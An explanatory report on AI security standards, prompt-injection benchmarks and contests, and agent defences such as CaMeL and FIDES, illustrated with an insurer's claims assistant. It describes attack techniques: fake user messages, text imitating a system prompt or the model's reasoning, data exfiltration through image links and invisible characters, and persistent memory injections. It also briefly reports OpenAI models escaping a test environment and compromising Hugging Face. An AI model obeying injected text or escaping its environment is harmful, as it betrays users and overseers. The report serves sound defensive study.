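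Provision 5.2.2-2 applies to developers who offer outside customers an API, a connection through which other programs can query the model. They have to apply controls against attacks that come through it. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of access, which slows an attacker who wants to reconstruct the model from its answers. It could also slow the poisoning of a model that keeps learning from its users' feedback. ETSI understandably sets no number, and a simple limit won't catch every attacker, because an insurer with a thousand clerks may legitimately send more queries in an hour than a patient attacker sends in a week.

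Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. In ordinary software, a programmer can often tell which parts a change affects and concentrate the tests on those. NCSC explains that changing the data, the model or the prompts can change how an AI system behaves, so an update meant to improve the assistant's Spanish might make it easier to deceive in English. The standard does not define a major update, so a developer could regard a few new lines in the system prompt as trivial even though they might alter the assistant's behaviour considerably.

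ETSI requires service providers to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and to tell users before updating a model. It only recommends that developers help by offering early access to the new model and versioned APIs. A versioned API lets the provider keep the claims assistant on the old model while it tests the new one.

The two provisions in 5.5.1 deal with disposal. A company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data has to involve the data custodians and securely dispose of these assets, so that security problems don't pass from one system to another. When it retires a system, it also has to involve the custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. If the provider fine-tuned a model on old claim files and later deleted only the files, someone who found a forgotten copy of the model might still recover a diagnosis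 from it.

ETSI words this simple idea poorly. It is hard to see how a company can both share ownership of a model and dispose of it, unless ETSI means surplus copies. Although the principle's title refers to "data and model disposal", the provision on retired systems doesn't mention the model's weights.

Not all of this is new. Pillitteri and Vassilev's list of SP 800-53 controls against model poisoning already included software integrity checks, which serve much the same purpose as hashes. The records of public training data are better evidence for a separate baseline, because an ordinary software firm has little reason to record where and when it collected millions of web pages.

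### How testable the wording is

An assessor can check the provision on hashes in a few minutes. She looks for the published hash, downloads the model, calculates its hash and compares the two. The developer either passes or fails, and another assessor would reach the same result.

Provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder. Under it, developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It doesn't specify which attacks, how many attempts the attacker gets or what success rate would count as failure. No product like the claims assistant could pass on a strict reading, since somebody will eventually find wording that deceives the model. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. If the provision is read loosely, a provider could pass by showing that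 the assistant resisted a dozen old attacks.

Most provisions lie between these two. An assessor can establish whether an inventory or an incident plan exists, but judging its quality takes more skill. She would have more trouble assessing the "proportionate protections" that developers must give to confidential model weights, because a foreign intelligence service and a curious employee call for very different protections, and the standard does not specify which threat the developer should protect against.

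Supporters of the baseline can reasonably reply that the standard has to suit a shop's chatbot as well as a model that a technology company sells to thousands of developers, and that a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. They can argue that the detail belongs in the guide, which is easier to revise. ETSI's guide applies the provisions to four cases: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a large commercial model and a small organisation's open model. It also scales the work to the organisation. A large company might adopt a formal risk management framework, while the small organisation can describe its method on an internal wiki page.

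For 5.1.2-2, the guide recommends working out the likely threats during design and choosing standard controls against them. The company documents each control and links it to specific test cases. An assessor can then ask for the list of threats, find the control that addresses each one and check whether the company ran the tests.

This makes the provision easier to audit, but the assessor then learns whether the provider did the work and may learn little about whether the assistant can withstand an attack. For chatbots, the guide recommends input validation (checks on incoming text) to prevent prompt injection. A provider could write ten test cases, pass them all and still have an assistant that follows a malicious instruction worded differently. The guide also doesn't cover how to verify conformity, which ETSI left to a separate specification, TS 104 216. The examples do help a provider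 decide what to build, and respondents to DSIT's consultation had repeatedly asked for such guidance.

### Threat catalogues

A company that follows the baseline has to know which attacks to plan for. The standard lists few, so ETSI's guide refers readers to catalogues that other organisations maintain. Two come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes free guidance on software security.

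OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications lists ten risks in products built on large language models (LLMs). ETSI's guide refers companies assessing outside components to the entry on supply-chain vulnerabilities, which it cites as LLM03. The insurer's provider would read that entry before downloading the free scanning model. The list is also short enough to use in staff training, as the guide suggests.

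The OWASP AI Exchange also covers systems that don't use language models. In its fraud detection example, ETSI recommends it to the company as a reference on threats and controls. One of the threats is evasion, in which an attacker alters the input, not the model, so that the model gets the answer wrong. A fraudster who notices that the model ignores small payments might split one large payment into several small ones.

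MITRE ATLAS, produced by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, concentrates on how attackers behave. NCSC describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and case studies for machine learning systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and linked the two. ETSI's guide recommends that a company developing a large model use both. The company might use ATT&CK to consider how an intruder could get into its training servers, and ATLAS to consider how someone could poison the training data without breaking in.

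All three catalogues can change faster than a European standard. ETSI's reference lists give no date for the AI Exchange or ATLAS, and under ETSI's rules an undated reference means the latest version. The April 2025 specification listed both as "necessary", so an edit by OWASP or MITRE could in principle have changed what companies had to do. In the final standard they are optional, so a company can ignore a new entry and still conform. Companies must update their staff training when substantial new AI threats emerge. The standard only recommends that they regularly update their threat analysis, although this would affect the design of the claims assistant more than training would.

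## The case for measuring security by attacking the system

ETSI's standard requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but sets no pass mark. People who build security benchmarks want to supply one. They argue that a checklist records what a provider did, such as listing threats or training its staff, while a test attack shows whether the product resists it. If testers sent the claims assistant 600 doctored invoices and it obeyed the hidden text in 30 of them, the insurer would have a failure rate of 5%. It could then ask a rival provider for its failure rate on the same test.

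The more practical half of the argument is that attacking systems helps buyers compare products. An insurer, for example, can't easily rank two suppliers by reading their risk assessments. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces draft guidance, NIST expects sound evaluation practices to help organisations decide which AI to buy. Public rankings already exist, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one from the research organisation FAR.AI. It tested four leading models to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. An insurer would understand a result given as a price, even if it isn't worried about its own system helping to design weapons.

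### How a security benchmark works

A benchmark starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, assumes an attacker who can place text in a web page, email or other content that an AI agent will read, but who doesn't control the model or the user's instructions. Much of today's agent testing builds on this benchmark.

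In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file. The attacker's goal, or injection task, is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark software inserts the attacker's text into something the agent must open to do its work, and the agent then uses simulated banking tools. When the agent stops, one short program checks whether it paid the bill and another checks whether money went to the attacker. Some benchmarks use a second language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that deceives the agent might also deceive the judge.

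The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting produced 629 security cases. The bank, for example, had 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, so it contributed 144 cases.

AgentDojo's three measures are now common. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it does what the attacker wanted.

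Suppose testers give the claims assistant 100 genuine tasks, then repeat each task with an instruction hidden in one of its documents. They run both sets with and without a filter that stops the assistant whenever a document seems to contain an instruction. The figures are invented.

| Result, out of 100 | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: assistant completes the task | 90 | 65 |
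| Attack: assistant completes the task safely | 50 | 25 |
| Attack: attacker succeeds | 40 | 5 |

The filter cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 5%. It also stops 25 genuine tasks that the assistant used to complete, because legitimate documents can contain instructions too, such as a doctor's request to forward a report to a specialist. Utility under attack halves, since the filter abandons the whole task when it detects an attack. In 70 of the 100 attacked cases, neither the clerk nor the attacker gets a result.

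Whether the filter is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If one email in 10,000 carried an attack, clerks would have to process about 7,500 extra emails by hand for each successful attack the filter prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the attack would leak the customer database.

Real defences show the same pattern. When Debenedetti and colleagues added an attack detector to OpenAI's GPT-4o, attack success fell to 8%, but utility under attack fell from 50% to 21%. Another defence, which made the agent choose its tools before reading any outside text, had almost the same attack success rate but kept utility under attack at 56%. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two defences held attack success to 7.5%, but the agent could complete 40% of its tasks with one and 90% with the other. Those percentages appear to be based on 40 cases, so small gaps between defences in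 that experiment mean little, though the gap between 40% and 90% is hard to dismiss.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is bad at completing tasks. A buyer who compared only the security scores of the ten models in AgentDojo's original tests would have chosen Command R+. It had the lowest attack success rate, about 1%, but it completed only a quarter of its tasks even without an attack.

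### From AgentDojo to newer agent benchmarks

GPT-4o had the highest attack success rate of the ten models, at 48%, although another table in the paper lists 58% for what appears to be the same attack. Success depended heavily on the attack's wording. Against GPT-4o, a bare "TODO" followed by the attacker's request worked in under 4% of cases, while an "important message" presented as coming from the user worked in 58%. The attackers needed little inside knowledge, since using the correct names of the user and the model raised success by only two percentage points over a neutral greeting.

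Running all 629 AgentDojo security cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, and the 97 ordinary tasks cost another $4. At that price, a provider could repeat the test after every update; ETSI recommends doing so after major ones. Debenedetti and colleagues warn against judging a defence by the default attacks alone, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add tasks, defences and attacks. Version 1.2.2 has 949 security cases, according to *AutoPI* (2026).

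Later benchmarks test agents in situations that AgentDojo left out. WASP, for example, tests them as they browse websites. According to *AgentDrift* (2026), attackers in WASP diverted agents from their tasks in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents carried out the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. These agents would therefore look far weaker if a benchmark counted every diversion as a successful attack than if it counted only attacks that achieved their full goal.

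AgentDyn makes it harder for a defence to score well by blocking everything. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that it has longer tasks, plans that change along the way and helpful instructions from third parties. The claims assistant would meet such instructions every day, for instance when a repair shop asks it to use the attached form. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents its own benchmark, cites tests on AgentDyn in which CaMeL, a restrictive defence, reduced attack success to zero for every model, but utility was also zero, with and without attacks.

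*INFUSE* (October 2026) is one of the newest agent benchmarks. It uses software engineering tasks and handwritten attacks, and human annotators checked a sample of the recorded runs.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (2024) | Email, banking, travel and messaging tasks | 97 user tasks, 629 attack cases at launch |
| WASP (2025) | Browses websites | Not comparable |
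| Agent Security Bench (2025) | Uses a wide range of tools | Ten scenarios, over 400 tools |
| AgentDyn (2026) | Shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks | 60 user tasks, 560 attack cases |
| INFUSE (October 2026) | Software engineering | 40 user tasks, 56 attack scenarios |

### Public competitions

A benchmark can include only the attacks its writers think of. Competitions offer prizes to outsiders for finding more. One such competition, LLMail-Inject, targeted an email assistant similar to the insurer's product and collected 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants, according to *IPI-proxy* (2026).

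*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, which the AI security company Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. In one of the 44 scenarios, contestants tried to get another patient's records from an AI medical assistant. AI judges ruled on each entry, and human experts could hear appeals.

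The contestants broke the agents' policies more than 62,000 times, and no model resisted every attack. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Some attackers wrote text that looked like a new system prompt. Others imitated the model's private reasoning to make it seem that the model had already approved the request.

Gray Swan turned the results into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). A stricter AI judge filtered the successful attacks, and the researchers kept up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour, about 4,700 in all. They then tried these on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their policies for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with more attempts most of them came close to 100%. More capable models were not consistently safer. Because the researchers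 selected attacks that had already worked, these figures apply to an attacker with a good library of working attacks, which few fraudulent claimants would have. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers couldn't tune their models to known attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on Gray Swan's next large contest on agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. One winning entry, hidden in a marketing email, made an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A program checked for the harmful action, and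 an AI judge scored how well the reply concealed it.

The models' attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with ART's much higher figures, because the Arena divides successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The 2025 contest's published average of 12.7% used sessions as the denominator, and dividing by attempts would give about 3.4%.

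Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more help than a fraudulent claimant would have. Participants could read the earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, but each attack had only one turn to work. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may not match how companies deploy them. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, helped write the paper, though even the most resistant model sometimes failed.

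The Arena produced a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. Gray Swan released the testing software but withheld most of the attack text, and offers to run the full set on request. *AutoPI* notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the benchmark in their reports, so an insurer's provider may well come across it when choosing a model.

Gray Swan has continued the contest with new rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists one in the last quarter of 2025, one in the first quarter of 2026, and others in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week bug bounty against "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it may do with them. Testing harnesses should make the results more useful to service providers, because an insurer's security depends on the harness as well as the model.

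### MLCommons and an industry standard

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes computing benchmarks, is trying to create a common test for companies, auditors and policymakers. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to get round a model's safety rules, so the benchmark doesn't simulate attacks by an outsider, such as the stranger who sends the insurer an invoice.

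The MLCommons test first measures how safely a system responds to ordinary prompts about hazardous subjects, using the hazard categories and automated evaluators from MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, AILuminate. It then applies jailbreak techniques to the prompts and measures again. The difference between the two results is called the "Resilience Gap". A system that responded safely to 95% of the ordinary prompts and 75% of the jailbreak prompts would have a gap of 20 percentage points. One version of the test uses text alone and another combines text with images.

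MLCommons tested 39 models, and none did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. MLCommons grades systems against a reference system. In the text results, published in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned "Excellent" and three earned "Very Good", which means somewhat better than the reference. These relative grades make systems easy to compare, but a buyer who wants to know how often a "Very Good" product fails would need the underlying rates.

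The buyer would also need the products' names, which MLCommons removed from the results. MLCommons acknowledges other limits: the test is in English, each attack gets one turn, and the evaluators make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. Automated grading can be especially unreliable for small models like the insurer's free scanner. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) found in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that small models' safety rankings changed substantially depending on how evaluators counted ambiguous answers.

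The benchmark's white paper, *AILuminate Security* by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, lists more than 40 authors. When MLCommons launched its earlier safety benchmark, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) named Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven among the working group's members, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm. Some of these companies sell AI models. Their knowledge is useful, and a standard they helped write is more likely to be adopted, but buyers would have more reason to trust it if MLCommons published results by name.

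MLCommons intended to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still described the benchmark on its website as a draft of version 0.5. For now, the benchmark is a promising method of measurement but not much help in choosing a supplier.

### NIST's guidance and testbed

A good benchmark can still produce a misleading score if testers run it badly. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and took comments on it until 31 March. The draft came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ExecutiveGov now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

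The draft has three groups of practices: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Testers of the claims assistant would first decide whether to measure resistance to hidden instructions or to dishonest staff, since different benchmarks cover each. They would then fix the model version and the tools it could use, and publish these details with the score so that others could repeat the test. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff and accepts that automated tests can't meet every objective. It considers these tests particularly useful for organisations short of time, money or expertise.

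In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar questions. An insurer cares about the second, because the invoices it will process aren't in the benchmark. NIST demonstrated its statistical method on 22 language models, but it used tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the questions don't adapt to the model as an attacker might.

Official guidance covers attacks less thoroughly. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, published a guide to automated evaluations that expressly excludes red teaming and tests of agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It refers readers to NIST's draft for some of the additional problems with agents. An organisation may end up designing its own test, and in August NIST released a draft method for doing so. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI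 Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes this draft, AI 200-2, as a four-stage method for building customised assessments. An insurer could use it to write a test with its own forms and payment rules.

NIST is also building a testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that keeps test data away from model developers (NIST, 2026). If a developer's training data contains a benchmark's questions, the model can score well by having seen the answers. In AITE, data providers submit a private dataset and a task, model providers submit a model, and NIST runs the test and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

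AITE doesn't yet measure security. NIST's *FAQs* list AITE's first three subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and it had results from only one model when it launched in July 2026. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and warns against expecting similar performance on other tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the launch to wider demand for independent testing after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. AITE's arrangement would suit security tests too. Gray Swan and MLCommons already withhold attacks, but both work closely with companies whose models they test, and a public body holding the attacks could be more independent of those companies.

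### Which attacks have benchmarks

Agent benchmarks focus on systems that are already running. Dziemian and colleagues compare eight earlier benchmarks, six of which test indirect prompt injection. They compare them by type of agent, concealment and whether the benchmark receives updates. The comparison doesn't cover training data, suppliers or stolen weights.

The benchmarks leave out many possible attacks. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, count 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques across the AI lifecycle, from data collection to incident response. They include tampered model repositories and compromised training infrastructure, and point out that securing an individual model can't address such threats.

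| Stage | Attack or weakness | Benchmark coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Poisoned data and backdoors | Few; Agent Security Bench includes backdoors |
| Development | Tampered components from suppliers | Few or none |
| Development and deployment | Theft of model weights | Few or none |
| Deployment | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Many |
| Deployment | Malicious instructions stored in an agent's memory | Few; Agent Security Bench includes memory poisoning |
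| Deployment | Mistakes by users | Few or none |
| Maintenance | New weaknesses after an update | Testers can rerun deployment benchmarks |
| End of life | Forgotten copies of data or models | Few or none |

Cost probably explains much of this. A tester can send hundreds of malicious emails to a finished agent for the price of a meal. Researchers have to train models to measure how well a training process resists poisoning, and Souly and colleagues trained 72. Testing whether thieves can steal a developer's weights would mean trying to break into that developer's computers, and the result would apply only to that company at that time. Ordinary penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, suits this problem better than a shared benchmark.

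*Bad Memory* (2026) observes that AgentDojo tests attacks within a single session and has no method for attacks that persist into later ones. This gap directly affects the claims assistant. For example, a hidden line in an invoice could make the assistant write "this customer's repairs need no inspection" in the claim file. A month later, the assistant could read its own note while handling a new claim and approve a fraudulent payment, which a test that ended with the first session would miss.

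Benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well claims staff would notice an attack. The Arena's judge assesses whether an agent's reply conceals an attack, but no clerk reads the reply. A clerk with sixty claims to finish might miss a warning that the judge would consider obvious, or spot a strange payment that the judge was not instructed to look for. Measuring this would require an experiment with claims staff doing their normal work.

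## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's second agent contest failed about once in 200 attempts. No known filter or training method stops every prompt injection, so some designers assume the model will sometimes follow an attacker's text. They work out what the claims assistant could do if that happened and remove the abilities that would cause serious harm.

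In December 2025, David C argued for the NCSC that prompt injection probably has no complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In ordinary computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. For example, a claimant can't open an insurer's database, but can write to an assistant that can. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model, designers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

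He would put the limits in ordinary program code, which an attacker can't override with persuasive text. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A garage can't search the customer database, so the assistant couldn't search it either while the garage's invoice was in its prompt. The garage also can't write in claim files, so the assistant couldn't save its own summary there, and the provider would need another component to do it.

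### What a data thief needs

To steal data by indirect injection, an attacker needs an assistant that can access private data, process untrusted content and send data out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an email assistant that can do all three. A user asks it to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

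Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. If the assistant can open only the attacker's email, it has nothing private to send. If it processes only messages from verified colleagues, the attacker's instruction doesn't reach it, unless a colleague forwards the email. If it can write drafts but can't send them, the stolen message stays in the drafts folder until the user notices it.

The claims assistant can't do its job without strangers' documents and private records, so its provider would probably restrict what it can send. But the provider has to find every way data can leave. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions images in a chat window. If an attacker gets the assistant to put private data in an image's web address, the user's browser sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image.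 The assistant could also hide data in a legitimate reply using invisible characters.

Attackers might also want something other than data. A deceived email assistant could delete an urgent message or ask a colleague to approve a risky request. A claimant who wants the insurer to pay for imaginary damage doesn't need to steal any data.

### Separating reading from planning

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want designers to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action. One of their six designs, Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, uses two models. Suppose a clerk asks the claims assistant to summarise a garage's invoice in the claim file and email the garage a receipt.

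1. The planning model receives the clerk's request but not the invoice. It lists the necessary actions: fetch the invoice, request a summary, save the summary and send a standard receipt to the garage's registered address.
2. An ordinary program fetches the invoice and passes it to the reading model, which has no tools.
3. The reading model returns a summary, and the program stores it under a name such as SUMMARY. The planning model can use the name in its plan but never receives the text.
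4. The program saves the summary in the claim file and sends the receipt.

If the invoice contains a hidden order to email other customers' records, only the reading model receives it, and that model can't send email. The order also can't add an action to the plan, but it can still lead the model to write a false summary, for instance one that describes the damage as verified.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that private data stays private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an injection that makes the reading model quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. The attacker gets the notes without changing the plan.

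### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, adds a check for this. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planning model writes its plan as a Python program, and a special interpreter runs it, records where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before every use of a tool. For example, a rule can block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it.

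Suppose the assistant's reply to the garage includes a sentence from a doctor's letter. The interpreter blocks the email because it has recorded that the reply draws on the letter and that only claims staff may read it. It doesn't have to recognise the sentence as medical or the invoice as malicious. A filter that looks for suspicious wording might let the same reply through. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes more generally that harm can come from what influenced an action as well as from its content.

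Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each type. FIDES also handles tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text, such as creating a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. The planning model can have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about the email and use only the answer. An attacker could falsify that answer, but it has almost no room for an instruction. If the planning model reads the whole email, FIDES marks the conversation as untrusted, and its rules can then block consequential actions.

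CaMeL's tracking has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that it doesn't mark a value as untrusted if the program skipped the line that would have changed it. For example, a plan might select form A and switch to form B if the invoice mentions an injury. If the program skips the switch, form A keeps its trusted label even though the invoice determined the choice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker can use such a choice to learn whether a private value is 0 or 1. This reveals much less than a stolen database would, but it matters if the value records whether someone has cancer.

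### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its security rules switched on, after the researchers corrected some of the benchmark's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
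|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In the paper's headline comparison, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Its average completion rate across the four settings is 50%, compared with 84% for an agent under no rules. The banking result is easy to explain because many of the tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent found in the data.

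In the office setting this was true of only 5% of tasks, so most of the loss there must have another cause. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of stored data or made unnecessary tool calls. A better planner helps. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had set no rules about data, so the fixed plan alone caused the drop. Most failures occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before it had the data and couldn't add a step it later needed.

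*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a larger loss of usefulness. In its tests of an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The figure of 29 may be too low, because developers have little reason to optimize a rival system. However, the result is consistent with the AgentDyn tests, in which CaMeL completed no tasks.

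The designs also cost more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can be much more expensive to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running 17 computer-use tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

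GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in another of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, so a provider might ask whether this trade-off is still worthwhile as models improve. But the researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answer the complaint about usefulness by abandoning the general-purpose agent. They expect an email assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because strangers' emails shouldn't decide what it does. The insurer's provider could list the tasks that clerks give the assistant and restrict each one separately. For a standard receipt, the model only needs to choose from a few fixed actions. A garage's request to use its own form is harder to handle, and the provider might leave that to the clerk. This takes more work than buying a filter, but it is probably the best approach for a product with a narrow purpose.

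### The six-agency guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives broader advice. The Directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

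| Risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, so an attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up, and an attacker exploits the old approval |
| Behaviour | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider added this to a routine request |
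| Structural | Agents accept each other's invented outputs and pass the errors on |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a payment decision, and nobody can tell which one caused a mistake |

The agencies organise their advice by stage. At the design stage, developers should separate agents with different functions and decide where people can interrupt them. During development, they should test agents against attacks, restrict them to approved tools and make it possible to return to an earlier version. Deployers should analyse the threats and isolate the agent from other systems, and operators should monitor its tool calls as well as its answers.

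Like NIST, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity. If the claims assistant shared an account with the insurer's fraud checker, investigators couldn't tell from the logs which had opened a file. The agencies also want each agent's identity backed by its own cryptographic keys, and they want the organisation to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any others.

The agencies also want agents to use credentials that expire when the job is done. The provider could give the claims assistant a key that opens one claim file and stops working after ten minutes. If the assistant then followed a hidden instruction to request other customers' records, the database would reject the request. The same limits would help when an agent exceeds its task on its own, without an attacker.

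Actions that do serious damage or are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network, should wait for a person's approval. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided for itself might be tricked into skipping it. Organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, give the agent more freedom as they learn how it behaves, and withdraw that freedom after failures. The insurer could let the assistant summarise invoices for a few months before allowing it to write in claim files.

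The guidance is sensible but hard to apply as a whole. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out a claims assistant that reads doctors' letters, however well the provider had protected it. But it also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations followed that advice. Some of its safeguards, such as a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, rely on another model that an attacker could deceive. These are useful extra layers, but not the kind of limit David C has in mind.

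The agencies refer readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for help with threats. They warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for LLM applications focus on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP now has a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which the agencies list as further reading. The insurer's provider should consult both OWASP lists, since its product is a language model with tools.

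### Approval by habit

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose a clerk handles 60 claims a day and the assistant asks for approval four times per claim, or 240 times a day. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, she would see one about every 42 working days. After thousands of harmless requests, she would probably not be reading carefully enough to notice it.

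Even a careful clerk would miss some attacks, because she can't see data hidden in invisible characters. How she receives the request also matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

The usual solution is to ask for approval less often. The agencies recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and how easily someone can undo them, so the assistant could save a note without asking but would need approval to change a bank account. Data tracking can make the remaining requests more informative. If the assistant tried to pay a new account, the approval screen could show the clerk that the account number came from the invoice and doesn't match the insurer's records. She could then check one fact rather than judge a whole email.

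### Permissions across connected agents

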